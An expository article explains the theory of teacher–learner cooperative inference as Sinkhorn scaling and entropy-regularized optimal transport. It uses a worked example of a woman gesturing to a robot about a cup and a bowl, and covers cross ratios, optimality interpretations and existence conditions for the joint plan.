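# Cooperative communication as optimal transport: Sinkhorn scaling of teacher and learner beliefs

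## The teacher–learner problem and how to compute its solution

In cooperative communication, one agent picks evidence to bring another agent to a particular belief, and the other agent interprets the evidence knowing that it was picked for that purpose. Cognitive scientists study this in parents and children, linguists in speakers and listeners, and roboticists in people who show a machine what to do. Much of this literature calls the first agent the teacher and the second the learner. What the teacher should show depends on how the learner will interpret it, and how the learner should interpret it depends on what the teacher would have shown in other circumstances. Since about 2017, a group at Rutgers University has worked out that this seemingly circular problem reduces to a simple calculation on a table of numbers, known as Sinkhorn scaling, which consists of rescaling the rows, rescaling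 the columns, and repeating.

Suppose a woman wants a robot to fetch one of two objects on a table, a cup close to her or a bowl behind it. Without speaking, she can either reach out a little way or stretch her hand past the cup towards the bowl. The short reach fits both objects because they lie in the same direction, but the long reach fits only the bowl. If the robot only checks which objects fit a gesture, it can't tell from the short reach which one she wants. If it also assumes she is being helpful, it can infer that she probably wants the cup, because she could have made the long reach for the bowl. And if she expects the robot to reason this way, she can use the short reach for the cup with some confidence.

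The possible data are the rows of a table M, and the possible hypotheses are its columns. The entry M(d,h) is a non-negative number for how consistent datum d is with hypothesis h. Here the data are two gestures, the short reach (datum 1) and the long reach (datum 2), and the hypotheses are two objects, the cup (hypothesis 1) and the bowl (hypothesis 2). The table is M = [1 1; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. Both agents know M. They also share a hypothesis prior c, where c(h) is the probability of each object before any gesture, and a data prior r, where r(d) is the probability of each gesture before anyone knows which object is wanted. Together, M, r and c are the pair's common ground.

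The unknowns are two more tables of the same shape. The teaching plan T contains T(d|h), the probability that the teacher sends d when she means h, so each of its columns sums to 1. The learning plan L contains L(h|d), the probability that the learner infers h after receiving d, so each of its rows sums to 1.

The idea comes from the psychology of teaching. Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman presented a preliminary version at the 2008 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) gave the full model and tested it on undergraduates. In one experiment, 18 students acted as teachers in a "rectangle game". Each saw a rectangle on a board and picked two points, which the computer marked as inside or outside, to help an absent learner guess the rectangle. The model puts inside points at opposite corners, since a learner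 who expects corners will draw the tightest rectangle around them, and a teacher who expects that will choose corners. After an adjustment for area, corners accounted for 87% of the students' inside points, and the band nearest the rectangle's edge for 97% of their outside points. The sample was small and the task artificial, but choosing points at random would not have produced this pattern. Shafto and colleagues claimed only that the model describes where a teacher's and learner's reasoning about each other would end, and they allowed that people might get there by some process without explicit recursion.

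### The two equations

If the learner knew the teaching plan, her inference would be an ordinary application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She would weigh each hypothesis by its prior and by how likely the teacher was to send this datum for it:

L(h|d) = T(d|h) c(h) / Σ_h′ T(d|h′) c(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all hypotheses and makes the row add up to 1. The teacher's equation has the same form with the roles exchanged. She favours data that would lead the learner to the right hypothesis, weighted by how readily she uses each datum in general:

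T(d|h) = L(h|d) r(d) / Σ_d′ L(h|d′) r(d′)

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) called this pair of equations cooperative inference in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*. Plans T and L that satisfy both equations form a fixed point, because each plan is already the Bayesian response to the other.

The learner's equation is standard belief revision, but the teacher's is a modelling choice, because probability theory does not require a teacher to send data in proportion to their effect on the learner. She could instead always send the best datum. Shafto and colleagues made the rule adjustable by raising L(h|d) to a power α. As α grows, the teacher's choice narrows to the best datum, and as α shrinks to zero, she picks at random among all the data that fit. They set α to 1 throughout their study, which gives the proportional rule. They argued that a softer rule is more robust, since a teacher who misjudges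 the learner's starting beliefs does less damage if she has not relied on a single datum. Their version also omits the data prior, which is equivalent to taking r as uniform.

The two equations do not determine the plans by themselves. With two data, two hypotheses and uniform priors, both equations are satisfied when both plans equal [p 1−p; 1−p p], for any p between 0 and 1. With p = 1 the pair have a perfect code. With p = 1/2 the gestures carry no information, and each agent responds correctly to the other's randomness. With p = 0 they again have a perfect code, but the short reach means the bowl and the long reach means the cup. The robot therefore cannot tell from mutual rationality alone which object to fetch. Shafto and colleagues noted that such systems have several solutions in general, and that specifying a starting distribution for the teacher's data is enough to select one. In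 the example, M is that starting point, and it brings the ordinary, pre-cooperative meaning of the gestures into the calculation.

We can solve the equations by alternating between them, starting with M. Substituting M for T in the learner's equation gives L, and substituting that L into the teacher's equation gives a new T. The new T then goes back into the learner's equation, and the process repeats until the tables stop changing. In psychological terms, each step adds one level of "she thinks that I think" reasoning.

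### Why taking turns is Sinkhorn scaling

Multiply the learner's equation by r(d) and the teacher's equation by c(h). Write A(d,h) for r(d) L(h|d), the learner's plan turned into a joint probability of datum and hypothesis, and B(d,h) for c(h) T(d|h), the same thing for the teacher's plan. The equations become

A(d,h) = r(d) × B(d,h) / (sum of row d of B)

B(d,h) = c(h) × A(d,h) / (sum of column h of A)

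Dividing each row d of B by its sum and multiplying it by r(d) gives A, whose rows sum to r. Rescaling the columns of A to sum to c gives B. Each rescaling is one Bayesian update, and alternating the two is exactly Sinkhorn scaling with row sums r and column sums c.

Yang and colleagues established the connection for uniform priors. In that case the factors r(d) and c(h) are constants that cancel, so the procedure normalizes the rows of M to sum to 1, then the columns, and repeats. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, held that normalizing to prescribed sums r and c had no statistical basis in this setting. Multiplying by the priors provides that basis, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) used it in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* to prove the result for arbitrary priors.

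When A and B converge to the same table, that table has both row sums r and column sums c. It is the joint plan P, where P(d,h) is the probability that the teacher means h and sends d. The same table solves an optimal transport problem, which is how Wang and colleagues arrived at it. For some combinations of zeros and priors, no table with the right sums exists, so existence must be checked separately.

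The scaling also makes explicit an assumption that is easy to miss in the Bayesian form. In the joint plan, the teacher's overall use of each datum, averaged over the hypotheses, must equal r. The woman therefore makes the long reach exactly as often as r specifies, however informative it is. One can think of r as her habits or as the effort each gesture takes, and either way it constrains the answer as firmly as M does.

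### The algorithm

1. Write down M with data as rows and hypotheses as columns, and the priors r and c, each summing to 1. Remove any row or column that consists only of zeros, and rescale the priors over what remains.
2. Multiply each row by r(d) divided by the row's current sum.
3. Multiply each column by c(h) divided by the column's current sum.
4. Compare the row sums with r. If the largest gap is below a chosen tolerance, such as one in a million, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.
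5. The table is now the joint plan P, up to the tolerance. Divide each column by its sum to get the teaching plan T, and each row by its sum to get the learning plan L.

A row of zeros in step 1 represents a datum that is inconsistent with every hypothesis, and a column of zeros represents a hypothesis that is inconsistent with all the data. Neither can be used in communication, and a zero sum would cause division by zero in step 2 or step 3.

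Wang and colleagues give a small example of how the priors enter the calculation. Let M = [1 1/2; 1/4 1], with both r and c equal to (3/8, 5/8). The rows of M sum to 3/2 and 5/4. Dividing by these sums gives [2/3 1/3; 1/5 4/5], and multiplying the rows by 3/8 and 5/8 gives [1/4 1/8; 1/8 1/2]. The columns of this table already sum to 3/8 and 5/8, so the calculation ends after one round, though most tables need more. Dividing the columns by their sums yields T = [2/3 1/5; 1/3 4/5], and dividing the rows by theirs yields L = [2/3 1/3; 1/5 4/5]. A teacher who wants to convey hypothesis 2 therefore sends datum 2 with probability 4/5.

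The original papers use different conventions. Wang and colleagues use the letters T and L for the joint tables and say "conditional communication plans" for what we call plans here. Yang and colleagues treat M as a likelihood and multiply its columns by the hypothesis prior before the first row step, whereas Wang and colleagues start with the row step. If c is not uniform, the early tables differ between the two versions, but Sinkhorn scaling converges to the same limit because multiplying a column by a constant does not affect that limit.

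### The cup and the bowl

With M = [1 1; 0 1] and uniform priors, we can scale the rows and columns to sum to 1. The table gives the plans after each round.

| Round | Learning plan L (after the row step) | Teaching plan T (after the column step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1/2 1/2; 0 1] | [1 1/3; 0 2/3] |
| 2 | [3/4 1/4; 0 1] | [1 1/5; 0 4/5] |
| 3 | [5/6 1/6; 0 1] | [1 1/7; 0 6/7] |
| k | [1−1/(2k) 1/(2k); 0 1] | [1 1/(2k+1); 0 1−1/(2k+1)] |
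| Limit | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |

The general line follows by induction. If the upper right entry of L is 1/(2k), the second column of L sums to 1 + 1/(2k), and dividing by that sum turns the entry into 1/(2k+1). The first row of T then sums to 1 + 1/(2k+1), and dividing again gives 1/(2k+2), which is the formula for the next round. (The 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues works the same example and prints 1/(2k) for T as well. The first round, where the entry is 1/3, shows that Yang and colleagues have the right formula.)

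In the first round the robot takes the gestures literally, so a short reach leaves it evenly split between cup and bowl, while a long reach tells it that the woman wants the bowl. She knows this, so when she wants the bowl she makes the long reach two times in three. The robot then takes her strategy into account. She is certain to make a short reach if she wants the cup and has a one in three chance of making it if she wants the bowl, so the robot puts the odds at three to one for the cup. She can then use the long reach even more often for the bowl, and the two keep adjusting in this way. The short reach comes to mean the cup because she has a better gesture for the bowl but not for the cup.

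In this example, this result is due entirely to the data prior. Because the lower left entry of the joint plan is zero, the row and column sums fix every other entry. The lower right entry must equal r(long), the upper left must equal c(cup), and the upper right gets what remains of the bowl's column, c(bowl) − r(long). With uniform priors the remainder is zero and the code is perfect. If the woman makes long reaches only a quarter of the time, so that r = (3/4, 1/4), the remainder is 1/4. She then uses the short reach for half of her requests for the bowl, and the robot can read a short reach as the cup with probability 2/3 at best. Someone who finds long reaches tiring would behave roughly this way. The robot can therefore rely on the inference from "she could have made the long reach" only if she is willing to make it often enough.

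### Graded evidence and the cross ratio

Real gestures are rarely so clear-cut. Suppose a person who wants the cup makes the short reach with probability 0.8 and overshoots to the long one with probability 0.2, while a person who wants the bowl makes the short reach with probability 0.4 and the long one with probability 0.6. Then M = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6]. With uniform priors, the rounds give the following values, to three decimals.

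| Round | L | T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.667 0.333; 0.250 0.750] | [0.727 0.308; 0.273 0.692] |
| 2 | [0.703 0.297; 0.283 0.717] | [0.713 0.293; 0.287 0.707] |
| 3 | [0.709 0.291; 0.289 0.711] | [0.711 0.290; 0.289 0.710] |
| Limit | [0.710 0.290; 0.290 0.710] | [0.710 0.290; 0.290 0.710] |

After three rounds, every entry is within about 0.002 of its limit. In the example with the zero, the unwanted entry of L is still 1/6 after three rounds and takes fifty rounds to fall to 0.01.

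One can find this limit without iterating by using the cross ratio, which row and column scaling leave unchanged. The cross ratio is the product of the two entries on the main diagonal divided by the product of the other two. For M it is (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.2) = 6, and for the first L, which is [2/3 1/3; 1/4 3/4] in exact fractions, it is (2/3 × 3/4) / (1/3 × 1/4) = 6. Scaling any row or column multiplies one entry in the numerator and one in the denominator by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

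With uniform priors, the rows and columns of the limit must all sum to 1, so a two-by-two limit has the form [p 1−p; 1−p p]. Its cross ratio is p²/(1−p)². Setting this equal to 6 gives p/(1−p) = √6 ≈ 2.449, so p ≈ 0.710, as in the table. The two equations permit a family of fixed points, and the cross ratio of M determines which one is the limit.

Larger square tables have more cross ratios. A positive diagonal is a choice of one non-zero entry from each row and each column, and a cross ratio is the ratio of the products of the entries on two such diagonals. The 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues gives the example [3 2 1; 0 1 1; 1 0 1], which has three positive diagonals with products 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying its columns by 3, 10 and 6 and its rows by 1, 1/2 and 2/3 gives [9 20 6; 0 5 3; 2 0 4]. The products on the corresponding diagonals of this second table are 180, 120 and 60, in the same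 proportions as in the first, so the two tables have the same Sinkhorn limit. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that, under uniform priors, a square table M with at least one positive diagonal scales to a given limit exactly when M and the limit have the same cross ratios.

This result makes the theory less sensitive to modelling details than it may appear. The fixed point stays the same if one researcher scores consistency from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, or if someone exaggerates every score for one hypothesis by the same factor. It also doesn't matter where in the recursion the calculation begins. A teacher may assume a learner who reads M literally, or one who has already reasoned one step about the teacher. Both learners come from M by row and column scaling, so they have the same cross ratios, and Wang and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that the teacher arrives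 at the same plan from either.

Conversely, if all the cross ratios of a table with no zeros equal 1, its columns are proportional to one another and the data do not distinguish between the hypotheses. In the two-by-two family, a cross ratio of 1 gives p = 1/2, where the gestures are useless. Scaling does not change cross ratios, so cooperation alone cannot create a distinction that M lacks. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) uses this invariance in a proof, together with the fact that a positive table with non-parallel columns must have some two-by-two cross ratio different from 1.

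In the graded example, mutual reasoning also makes one gesture less reliable. A literal robot trusts the long reach with probability 0.75, but at the fixed point this falls to 0.71, while trust in the short reach rises from 0.67 to 0.71. The data prior r is again responsible. Under M, people make the short reach 60% of the time, averaged over the two objects, but a uniform r requires 50%. The woman therefore has to replace some of her short reaches with long ones, and some of those are for the cup. Had r been (0.6, 0.4), the first table would already have had the right sums. The fixed point would have been M itself as the teaching plan and the literal robot's reading as the learning plan, and no level of mutual reasoning would have changed them. The choice of r therefore needs care, because the uniform prior used in most worked examples is a substantive assumption about how the teacher behaves.

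### What to put in M

In the strictest reading, M contains only ones and zeros, which record whether each hypothesis is compatible with each datum. This suits logical or rule-based concepts, such as whether a point lies inside a rectangle. Yang and colleagues also allow M(d,h) to be the probability that h is consistent with d, for two situations. The learner may be unsure which of several learning scenarios she is in, in which case the entry is the share of scenarios where datum and hypothesis agree, or the data may contain measurement noise. They further allow M to hold degrees of consistency. The probabilities of gestures given objects in the graded example are a likelihood in the ordinary statistical sense, and a likelihood is the natural choice when one has records of how people behave when they are not trying to teach. M can contain any non-negative numbers because the first step normalizes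 every table.

Shafto and colleagues took their starting distributions from two accounts of how unhelpful data might arise. Under weak sampling, someone draws an example at random from everything available and then labels it correctly, so every datum that fits a hypothesis has the same probability, whatever the hypothesis. Under strong sampling, someone draws at random only from the examples that are true of the hypothesis, so a narrow hypothesis gives each of its few examples a higher probability. A literal learner draws different conclusions from the two, because strong sampling favours narrow hypotheses. But for a given list of data and hypotheses, the two tables differ only by a constant factor in each column, so their cross ratios agree and the full calculation ends at the same fixed point. In the cup and bowl example, weak sampling gives [1 1; 0 1] and strong sampling gives [1 1/2;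 0 1/2], and both lead to the perfect code.

The choice between a zero and a small number has much larger consequences. Scaling multiplies entries by positive factors, so a zero in M stays zero in every later table and in both plans. Writing a zero therefore means that the teacher will never use that datum for that hypothesis. Non-zero entries can still shrink to zero in the limit, as the upper right entry does with the cup and the bowl. Suppose the modeller has doubts and replaces the zero in [1 1; 0 1] with 0.01, to allow for someone who wants the cup occasionally overshooting towards the bowl. The cross ratio is now 1/0.01 = 100, its square root is 10, and with uniform priors p = 10/11, or about 0.91. The 0.01 entry turns a perfect code into one that fails about one time in eleven, because p/(1−p) depends on the square root of the cross ratio. To reduce the failure rate to one in a hundred,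 the entry would have to be about one in ten thousand.

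## What the fixed point optimizes: the optimal transport reading

Any joint plan with row sums r and column sums c produces a fixed point, because its teaching and learning plans come from the same joint probabilities and so are Bayesian responses to each other. This is why the two equations allowed every p between 0 and 1 in the two-by-two case. Sinkhorn scaling selects the one plan in this family that solves the transport problem of Wang and colleagues. Their problem is a version of one that mathematicians and economists had long studied for other purposes.

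### Moving one distribution onto another

Gaspard Monge posed the optimal transport problem in 1781, when he asked how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Suppose two heaps of half a tonne each have to fill two holes of half a tonne each. Carting earth from heap 1 costs 1 per tonne to hole 1 and 2 per tonne to hole 2. From heap 2, it costs 4 per tonne to hole 1 and 2 per tonne to hole 2. Sending heap 1 to hole 1 and heap 2 to hole 2 costs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Swapping the holes costs 1 + 2 = 3, and splitting the heaps between the holes costs something in between.

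In communication, optimal transport moves probability between two priors, r and c. The plan P is a joint distribution that gives the probability of pairing each datum d with each hypothesis h, and C(d,h) is the cost of that pairing. The optimal plan has the smallest expected cost, Σ C(d,h) P(d,h), of all plans with row sums r and column sums c.

Minimum-cost plans tend to be extreme. For a table with n rows and n columns, at least one such plan has at most 2n − 1 non-zero entries, so it pairs most data with only one or two hypotheses. With two data, two hypotheses and uniform priors, the minimum-cost plan is one of the two perfect codes unless both codes have the same cost. Plain transport therefore can't produce the graded plans of the previous section.

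Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, changed the problem for reasons that had nothing to do with teaching. He wanted to compare images by the cost of turning one histogram into another, and the exact methods took more than a few seconds per pair once the histograms had a few hundred bins. His remedy was to subtract a multiple of the plan's entropy from the cost. Entropy measures how evenly a table spreads its probability:

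H(P) = −Σ P(d,h) log P(d,h)

It is zero when one entry holds all the probability and largest when all entries are equal. Entropy-regularized optimal transport is the problem

minimize Σ C(d,h) P(d,h) − (1/λ) H(P)

over all tables with row sums r and column sums c. The greediness λ is a positive number that sets the weight of cost against entropy. When λ is large, the entropy term hardly matters and the solution approaches a cheapest plan. When λ is small, the solution spreads out. Cuturi found that the smoothed problem was several orders of magnitude faster to solve, and that the resulting distance classified handwritten digits more accurately than the exact one.

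Wang and colleagues use the same objective but leave out the minus sign when they define H. As written, their formula would penalize spread and again produce the extreme plans, so the omission must be a slip.

### From the Lagrangian to Sinkhorn scaling

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. Attach a multiplier a(d) to the condition that row d sums to r(d), and a multiplier b(h) to the condition that column h sums to c(h). The Lagrangian is

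Σ C(d,h) P(d,h) + (1/λ) Σ P(d,h) log P(d,h) + Σ_d a(d) [Σ_h P(d,h) − r(d)] + Σ_h b(h) [Σ_d P(d,h) − c(h)]

At the minimum, its derivative with respect to each entry P(d,h) is zero:

C(d,h) + (1/λ) [log P(d,h) + 1] + a(d) + b(h) = 0

Solving for the entry gives

P(d,h) = exp(−1 − λa(d)) × exp(−λC(d,h)) × exp(−λb(h))

The first factor depends only on the datum and the last only on the hypothesis. Calling them u(d) and v(h), one can write the whole table as

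P = diag(u) exp(−λC) diag(v)

where the exponential acts on each entry separately, diag(u) multiplies each row by its factor, and diag(v) does the same for the columns. The solution is therefore the table exp(−λC) with its rows and columns rescaled. The required sums determine the factors:

u(d) = r(d) / Σ_h exp(−λC(d,h)) v(h)

v(h) = c(h) / Σ_d u(d) exp(−λC(d,h))

Each formula depends on the result of the other, so we set every v(h) to 1, compute u, use u to compute a new v, and repeat. Computing u is the row step of Sinkhorn scaling, and computing v is the column step. The objective is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. A zero in the table corresponds to an infinite cost. With zeros, as with the cup and the bowl, some factors can grow without limit while the table converges.

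The graded gestures example can be checked by hand. Let M = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6], with uniform priors and λ = 1. Setting C = −log M elementwise makes exp(−C) = M and gives the costs [0.223 0.916; 1.609 0.511]. Every joint plan whose rows and columns sum to the priors has the form [p/2 (1−p)/2; (1−p)/2 p/2], so one can try different values of p.

| p | Expected cost | Entropy | Cost minus entropy | Chance that the robot picks the right object |
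|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reversed code) | 1.263 | 0.693 | 0.570 | 1 |
| 1/2 (useless gestures) | 0.815 | 1.386 | −0.571 | 0.5 |
| 0.710 (Sinkhorn limit) | 0.627 | 1.295 | −0.669 | 0.588 |
| 1 (perfect code) | 0.367 | 0.693 | −0.326 | 1 |

Setting the derivative of cost minus entropy to zero gives log(p/(1−p)) = (log 6)/2, so p/(1−p) = √6, which matches the earlier value from the cross ratio.

### The costs of the two agents

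So far C has been an arbitrary table. Wang and colleagues give each agent a cost that depends on the other. For the teacher it is

C_T(d,h) = −log L(h|d) + S(d)

The first term is zero if the learner is certain to infer h from d, and it grows without limit as that probability falls to zero. The second term, S(d), is the expense of sending d. The learner's cost mirrors it:

C_L(d,h) = −log T(d|h) + S′(h)

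where S′(h) depends on the learner's prior for h. A hypothesis is cheap for the learner if the teacher would have been likely to send this datum for it.

Substituting the teacher's cost into exp(−λC) gives L(h|d)^λ × exp(−λS(d)). The expense S(d) multiplies every entry in row d by the same factor, so the next row step removes it. The expense also doesn't change which plan optimizes the objective, because the teacher sends d with overall probability r(d) under every permitted plan, and her expected expense is therefore always Σ r(d) S(d). In this model, a woman who finds the long reach tiring will not make it less often unless the modeller also lowers r for the long reach. In their proof for arbitrary priors, Wang and colleagues tie the expense to the logarithm of the data prior, with a sign that conflicts with their definition of the cost. The conflict is harmless because the row step cancels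 the factor either way.

The same cancellation explains why the teacher and learner arrive at one joint plan even though they solve different problems. If the teacher assumes a literal learner, it starts from M with each row divided by its sum. Raising this to the power λ gives M^λ (each entry of M raised to λ) with rescaled rows. The learner, assuming a literal teacher, starts from M with each column divided by its sum and obtains M^λ with rescaled columns. Both tables have the cross ratios of M^λ, so scaling them to the same r and c produces the same limit. For the same reason, the earlier result that the teacher reaches the same plan with a literal learner as with a one-step learner holds at any λ. These results require both agents to use the same λ. If the woman used λ = 2 and the robot λ = 1 in the graded example, her cross ratio would be 36 and the robot's would be 6, so their plans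 would differ.

Greediness resembles the exponent α in the pedagogical model of Shafto and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues list that model as an instance of their framework with λ fitted to data. But when the recursion runs to the end, the two parameters give the same result only when both equal 1. The exponent λ acts once, on the starting table, whereas α acts every time the teacher responds to the learner. With α = 2, the graded cross ratio grows from 6 to 36 to 1,296 and so on, and the pair approaches a perfect code. With λ = 2, it stays at 36, and p settles at 6/7. With α below 1, the repeated powers shrink the cross ratio to 1, and the gestures become useless. The difference matters to anyone who fits either parameter to behaviour, but it does not affect the results of Shafto and colleagues, who used α = 1.

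### What "optimal" means

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one table of probabilities is from another:

KL(P‖K) = Σ P(d,h) log [P(d,h) / K(d,h)]

If both tables have the same total, the divergence is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. It is large when P puts a lot of probability where K has little. Setting K = exp(−λC) and expanding the logarithm gives

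KL(P‖K) = Σ P(d,h) log P(d,h) + λ Σ C(d,h) P(d,h)

which is λ times the regularized transport cost. Minimizing one therefore minimizes the other. The entries of K need not sum to 1, because dividing K by a constant only adds a constant to the divergence. The monograph *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), by Gabriel Peyré and Cuturi, describes the solution as the projection of K onto the set of plans with the given sums, much as one drops a perpendicular from a point to a plane.

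Each half-round of the calculation is also a projection. Rescaling the rows of the current table gives the closest table, in this sense, whose rows sum to r, and rescaling the columns does the same for the column sums. *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* (2014) derives Sinkhorn scaling this way, by projecting alternately onto the set of tables with the required row sums and the set with the required column sums. In the teacher–learner setting, each Bayesian update makes the smallest change to the table that restores one of the two priors.

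At λ = 1, K has the cross ratios of M, so the joint plan is the table closest to M that has the required sums. Wang and colleagues call this plan statistically and information-theoretically optimal, but this kind of optimality does not directly measure how often the learner gets the right answer. In the table above, the robot picks the right object 59% of the time at the optimum. Either perfect code would satisfy the same priors and never fail, so a pair who cared only about success would agree on one of them. The optimal plan stays close to M, under which people who want the cup sometimes make the long reach.

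A larger λ brings the plan closer to a code. In the graded example p/(1−p) equals 6^(λ/2), so the chance of success rises to 76% at λ = 2 and 95% at λ = 4, but small differences between the two agents' tables also have a larger effect. As λ goes to infinity, the plan converges to one with the lowest transport cost, and if several plans tie, to the most evenly spread of them. If M has no zeros, P(d,h) approaches r(d) c(h) as λ approaches zero, and in that limit the datum carries no information about the hypothesis.

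### The likelihood reading

Wang and colleagues also describe the joint plan as a maximum-likelihood plan for transmitting beliefs. The likelihood here is the probability of a record of exchanges, not the probability that communication succeeds. If a record contains n pairs of datum and hypothesis in proportions P̂(d,h), and the true probabilities are Q(d,h), the record's log-likelihood is n Σ P̂(d,h) log Q(d,h). Choosing Q to maximize it is therefore the same as minimizing KL(P̂‖Q). Among all scalings of the rows and columns of M, the best fit is the one whose row and column sums match those of the record, and Sinkhorn scaling finds it. Statisticians have long used this procedure for the same purpose and call it iterative proportional fitting.

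Suppose the observer records 100 requests, 50 with each gesture and 50 for each object, and assumes that the cross ratio is 6. The best-fitting table then has an expected count of about 35.5 short reaches for the cup, even if the observer recorded 45, because only the totals affect the fit within this family. The likelihood reading therefore assumes the cross ratios of M instead of estimating them from the record. It justifies the joint plan as an estimate of what people do, for an observer who knows the totals and believes M, but it gives the pair no reason to behave that way.

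### The rate–distortion reading

Rate–distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It asks how faithfully a signal can represent a source when only so many bits are available. Bits enter the transport problem through the mutual information between datum and hypothesis, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from knowing the other:

I(P) = H(r) + H(c) − H(P)

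Since r and c do not change, any fall in the entropy of P is an equal rise in its mutual information. The regularized objective is therefore, up to a constant,

Σ C(d,h) P(d,h) + (1/λ) I(P)

The teacher and learner minimize the transport cost plus 1/λ times the amount of information their gestures carry. In the graded example, each gesture carries 0.13 bits at λ = 1 and 0.41 bits at λ = 2, compared with one bit under a perfect code.

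One of the paper's three reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS wrote that the penalty on information seemed to come out of nowhere and that its purpose was unclear. Shuchan Wang's *Information-Theoretic Equivalence of Entropic Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport* (2022) later gave it a definite meaning. Wang considers a sender with a long sequence of n hypotheses that follow the sender's belief. The sender may transmit nR bits, and the receiver must turn them into a sequence that follows the receiver's own belief. The lowest average cost they can reach is the minimum of Σ C(d,h) P(d,h) over joint plans with those two beliefs as row and column sums and mutual information of at most R. For each R, some λ gives the penalized problem the same solution.

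In the proof, about 2^(n[H(r) + H(c)]) pairs of sequences are compatible with the two beliefs separately, and about 2^(nH(P)) of them are also compatible with the joint plan. Singling out a pair of the second kind therefore takes about n × I(P) bits. This makes the optimality claim precise, but for a rather different situation. The theorem is about long sequences that the sender encodes as a block, and Shuchan Wang assumes a central controller that computes the encoding scheme and distributes it beforehand. The cost function is also supplied from outside. A woman making a single gesture to a robot has no block to encode and no controller, and nothing obvious limits her to a fraction of a bit.

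### Why should the frequency of each datum be fixed?

In Monge's problem, the heaps have fixed sizes and all the earth must be moved. In communication, r similarly constrains how often the teacher uses each datum overall. The Bayesian equations use r(d) as a weight, and as the recursion continues, the teacher's overall rate of using d approaches r(d). In the cup and bowl example with uniform priors, the woman's overall rate of long reaches is 1/3 after the first round, 2/5 after the second and 3/7 after the third, and it tends to 1/2, the value of r for a long reach.

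At λ = 1, the quota accounts for the whole difference between the cooperative plan and M. Without the row condition, the table closest to M with column sums c is M with its columns rescaled, which is the plan of a literal teacher, who does not model the learner. If one instead removes the row condition from the teacher's own transport problem, a single column step solves it, and she sends d in proportion to L(h|d)^λ exp(−λS(d)). This is the speaker's rule in pragmatic language models, and here the expense S(d) does affect her choices. Her choices now also depend on which learner she assumes. With the cup and the bowl, λ = 1 and no expense, she uses the short reach for a third of her requests for the bowl if she assumes the robot is literal, and for a quarter if she assumes it is a one-step learner. The two starting points lead to the same plan only when the row sums are fixed.

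Some teachers do face a quota. Wang and colleagues (2018) describe a teacher who must convey n hypotheses at once using n data, one for each hypothesis. Every datum then occurs exactly once, so r is uniform by the definition of the task. A quota can also make sense in an established practice, such as a language in which listeners already know how common each word is, although those frequencies result from what speakers chose to say. In Shuchan Wang's model, the receiver's output must match the receiver's own belief by assumption, as when a consultant adapts general market information to the profile of a client's business.

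The woman at the table is in none of these situations. Nothing requires her to make the long reach half the time, and if it tires her, she will presumably weigh the effort against the risk of getting the wrong object. The one-step rule includes this trade-off, but it disappears in the full recursion.

Wang and colleagues build the quota into the teacher's goal, which they define as transforming the prior over hypotheses into the prior over data at least cost. None of the NeurIPS reviewers objected to this. One came close by pointing out that pragmatic language models include costs while the pedagogical models do not, and by asking which settings of the transport problem reproduce each of them. Part of the answer is that the cost term S(d) matters after one step but cancels at the fixed point. Another reviewer complained that the paper ignored game theory. A game-theoretic treatment would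 have exposed the issue, because in a signalling game the frequency of each message results from the players' strategies and is not set in advance by the analyst.

The group's later work offers a way to relax the assumption. Wang, Wang and Shafto, in *Generalized Belief Transport*, place cooperative communication alongside ordinary Bayesian inference and classification as special cases of unbalanced optimal transport, in which a plan may miss the required sums at a price. To see what this does to the cup and the bowl, keep the column sums fixed and λ = 1, and add to KL(P‖M) a penalty of τ times the divergence of the actual row sums from r. If y is the share of requests for the bowl that the woman makes with the short reach, the minimum satisfies

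y/(1−y) = [(1−y)/(1+y)]^τ

When τ = 0, there is no quota and y is 1/2, the literal teacher's value. It falls to 1/3 at τ = 1, about 0.26 at τ = 2 and about 0.11 at τ = 10. It reaches zero, giving the pair their perfect code, only in the limit of an infinite penalty.

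## Checking that a fixed point exists and is unique

The transport problem has a solution only if at least one table has row sums r, column sums c and a zero wherever M has a zero. We can call such a table an admissible plan. Without one, the pair has no joint plan. As Guillaume Wang (2026), in *Almost-sharp O(k^{-1} log k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm*, points out, existence depends only on the priors and on the positions of the zeros. It also doesn't depend on the greediness λ, because M^λ has the same zeros as M. One can therefore check before scaling anything, starting with the easiest case:

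1. If M has no zeros, a joint plan exists for all priors.
2. If M is square and both priors are uniform, a joint plan exists if and only if M has a positive diagonal.
3. Otherwise, take any group of data and collect every hypothesis that fits at least one of them. A joint plan exists if and only if the group's total probability under r never exceeds the total probability of those hypotheses under c.

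Assume from here on that M has no row or column of zeros and that all prior probabilities are positive.

### Tables without zeros

If M is positive everywhere, the table with entries r(d) c(h) is an admissible plan. The set of admissible plans is closed and bounded, and the divergence KL(P‖M) is continuous on it, so at least one plan minimizes it.

Suppose two different plans attained the minimum. Their average would also have row sums r and column sums c. Because x log x is strictly convex, its value halfway between two points is lower than the average of its values at those points. The averaged plan would therefore have a smaller divergence than either of the two, which is a contradiction. So the joint plan is unique. It also has no zeros. If it had one, moving a little probability towards the table r(d) c(h) would lower the divergence, because the slope of x log x falls without limit as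 x approaches zero.

This proof of uniqueness doesn't assume that M is positive. It works whenever an admissible plan exists, so zeros in M can prevent a solution from existing but can't create more than one. However, the joint plan is unique only for a given M, since every admissible plan satisfies the two Bayesian equations.

Richard Sinkhorn stated in 1964 that alternately normalizing the rows and columns of a positive square table converges. According to the historical notes in *Matrix scaling, explicit Sinkhorn limits, and arithmetic* (2019), he didn't prove it then, and proofs came later, including one by Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp.

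### Square tables with uniform priors

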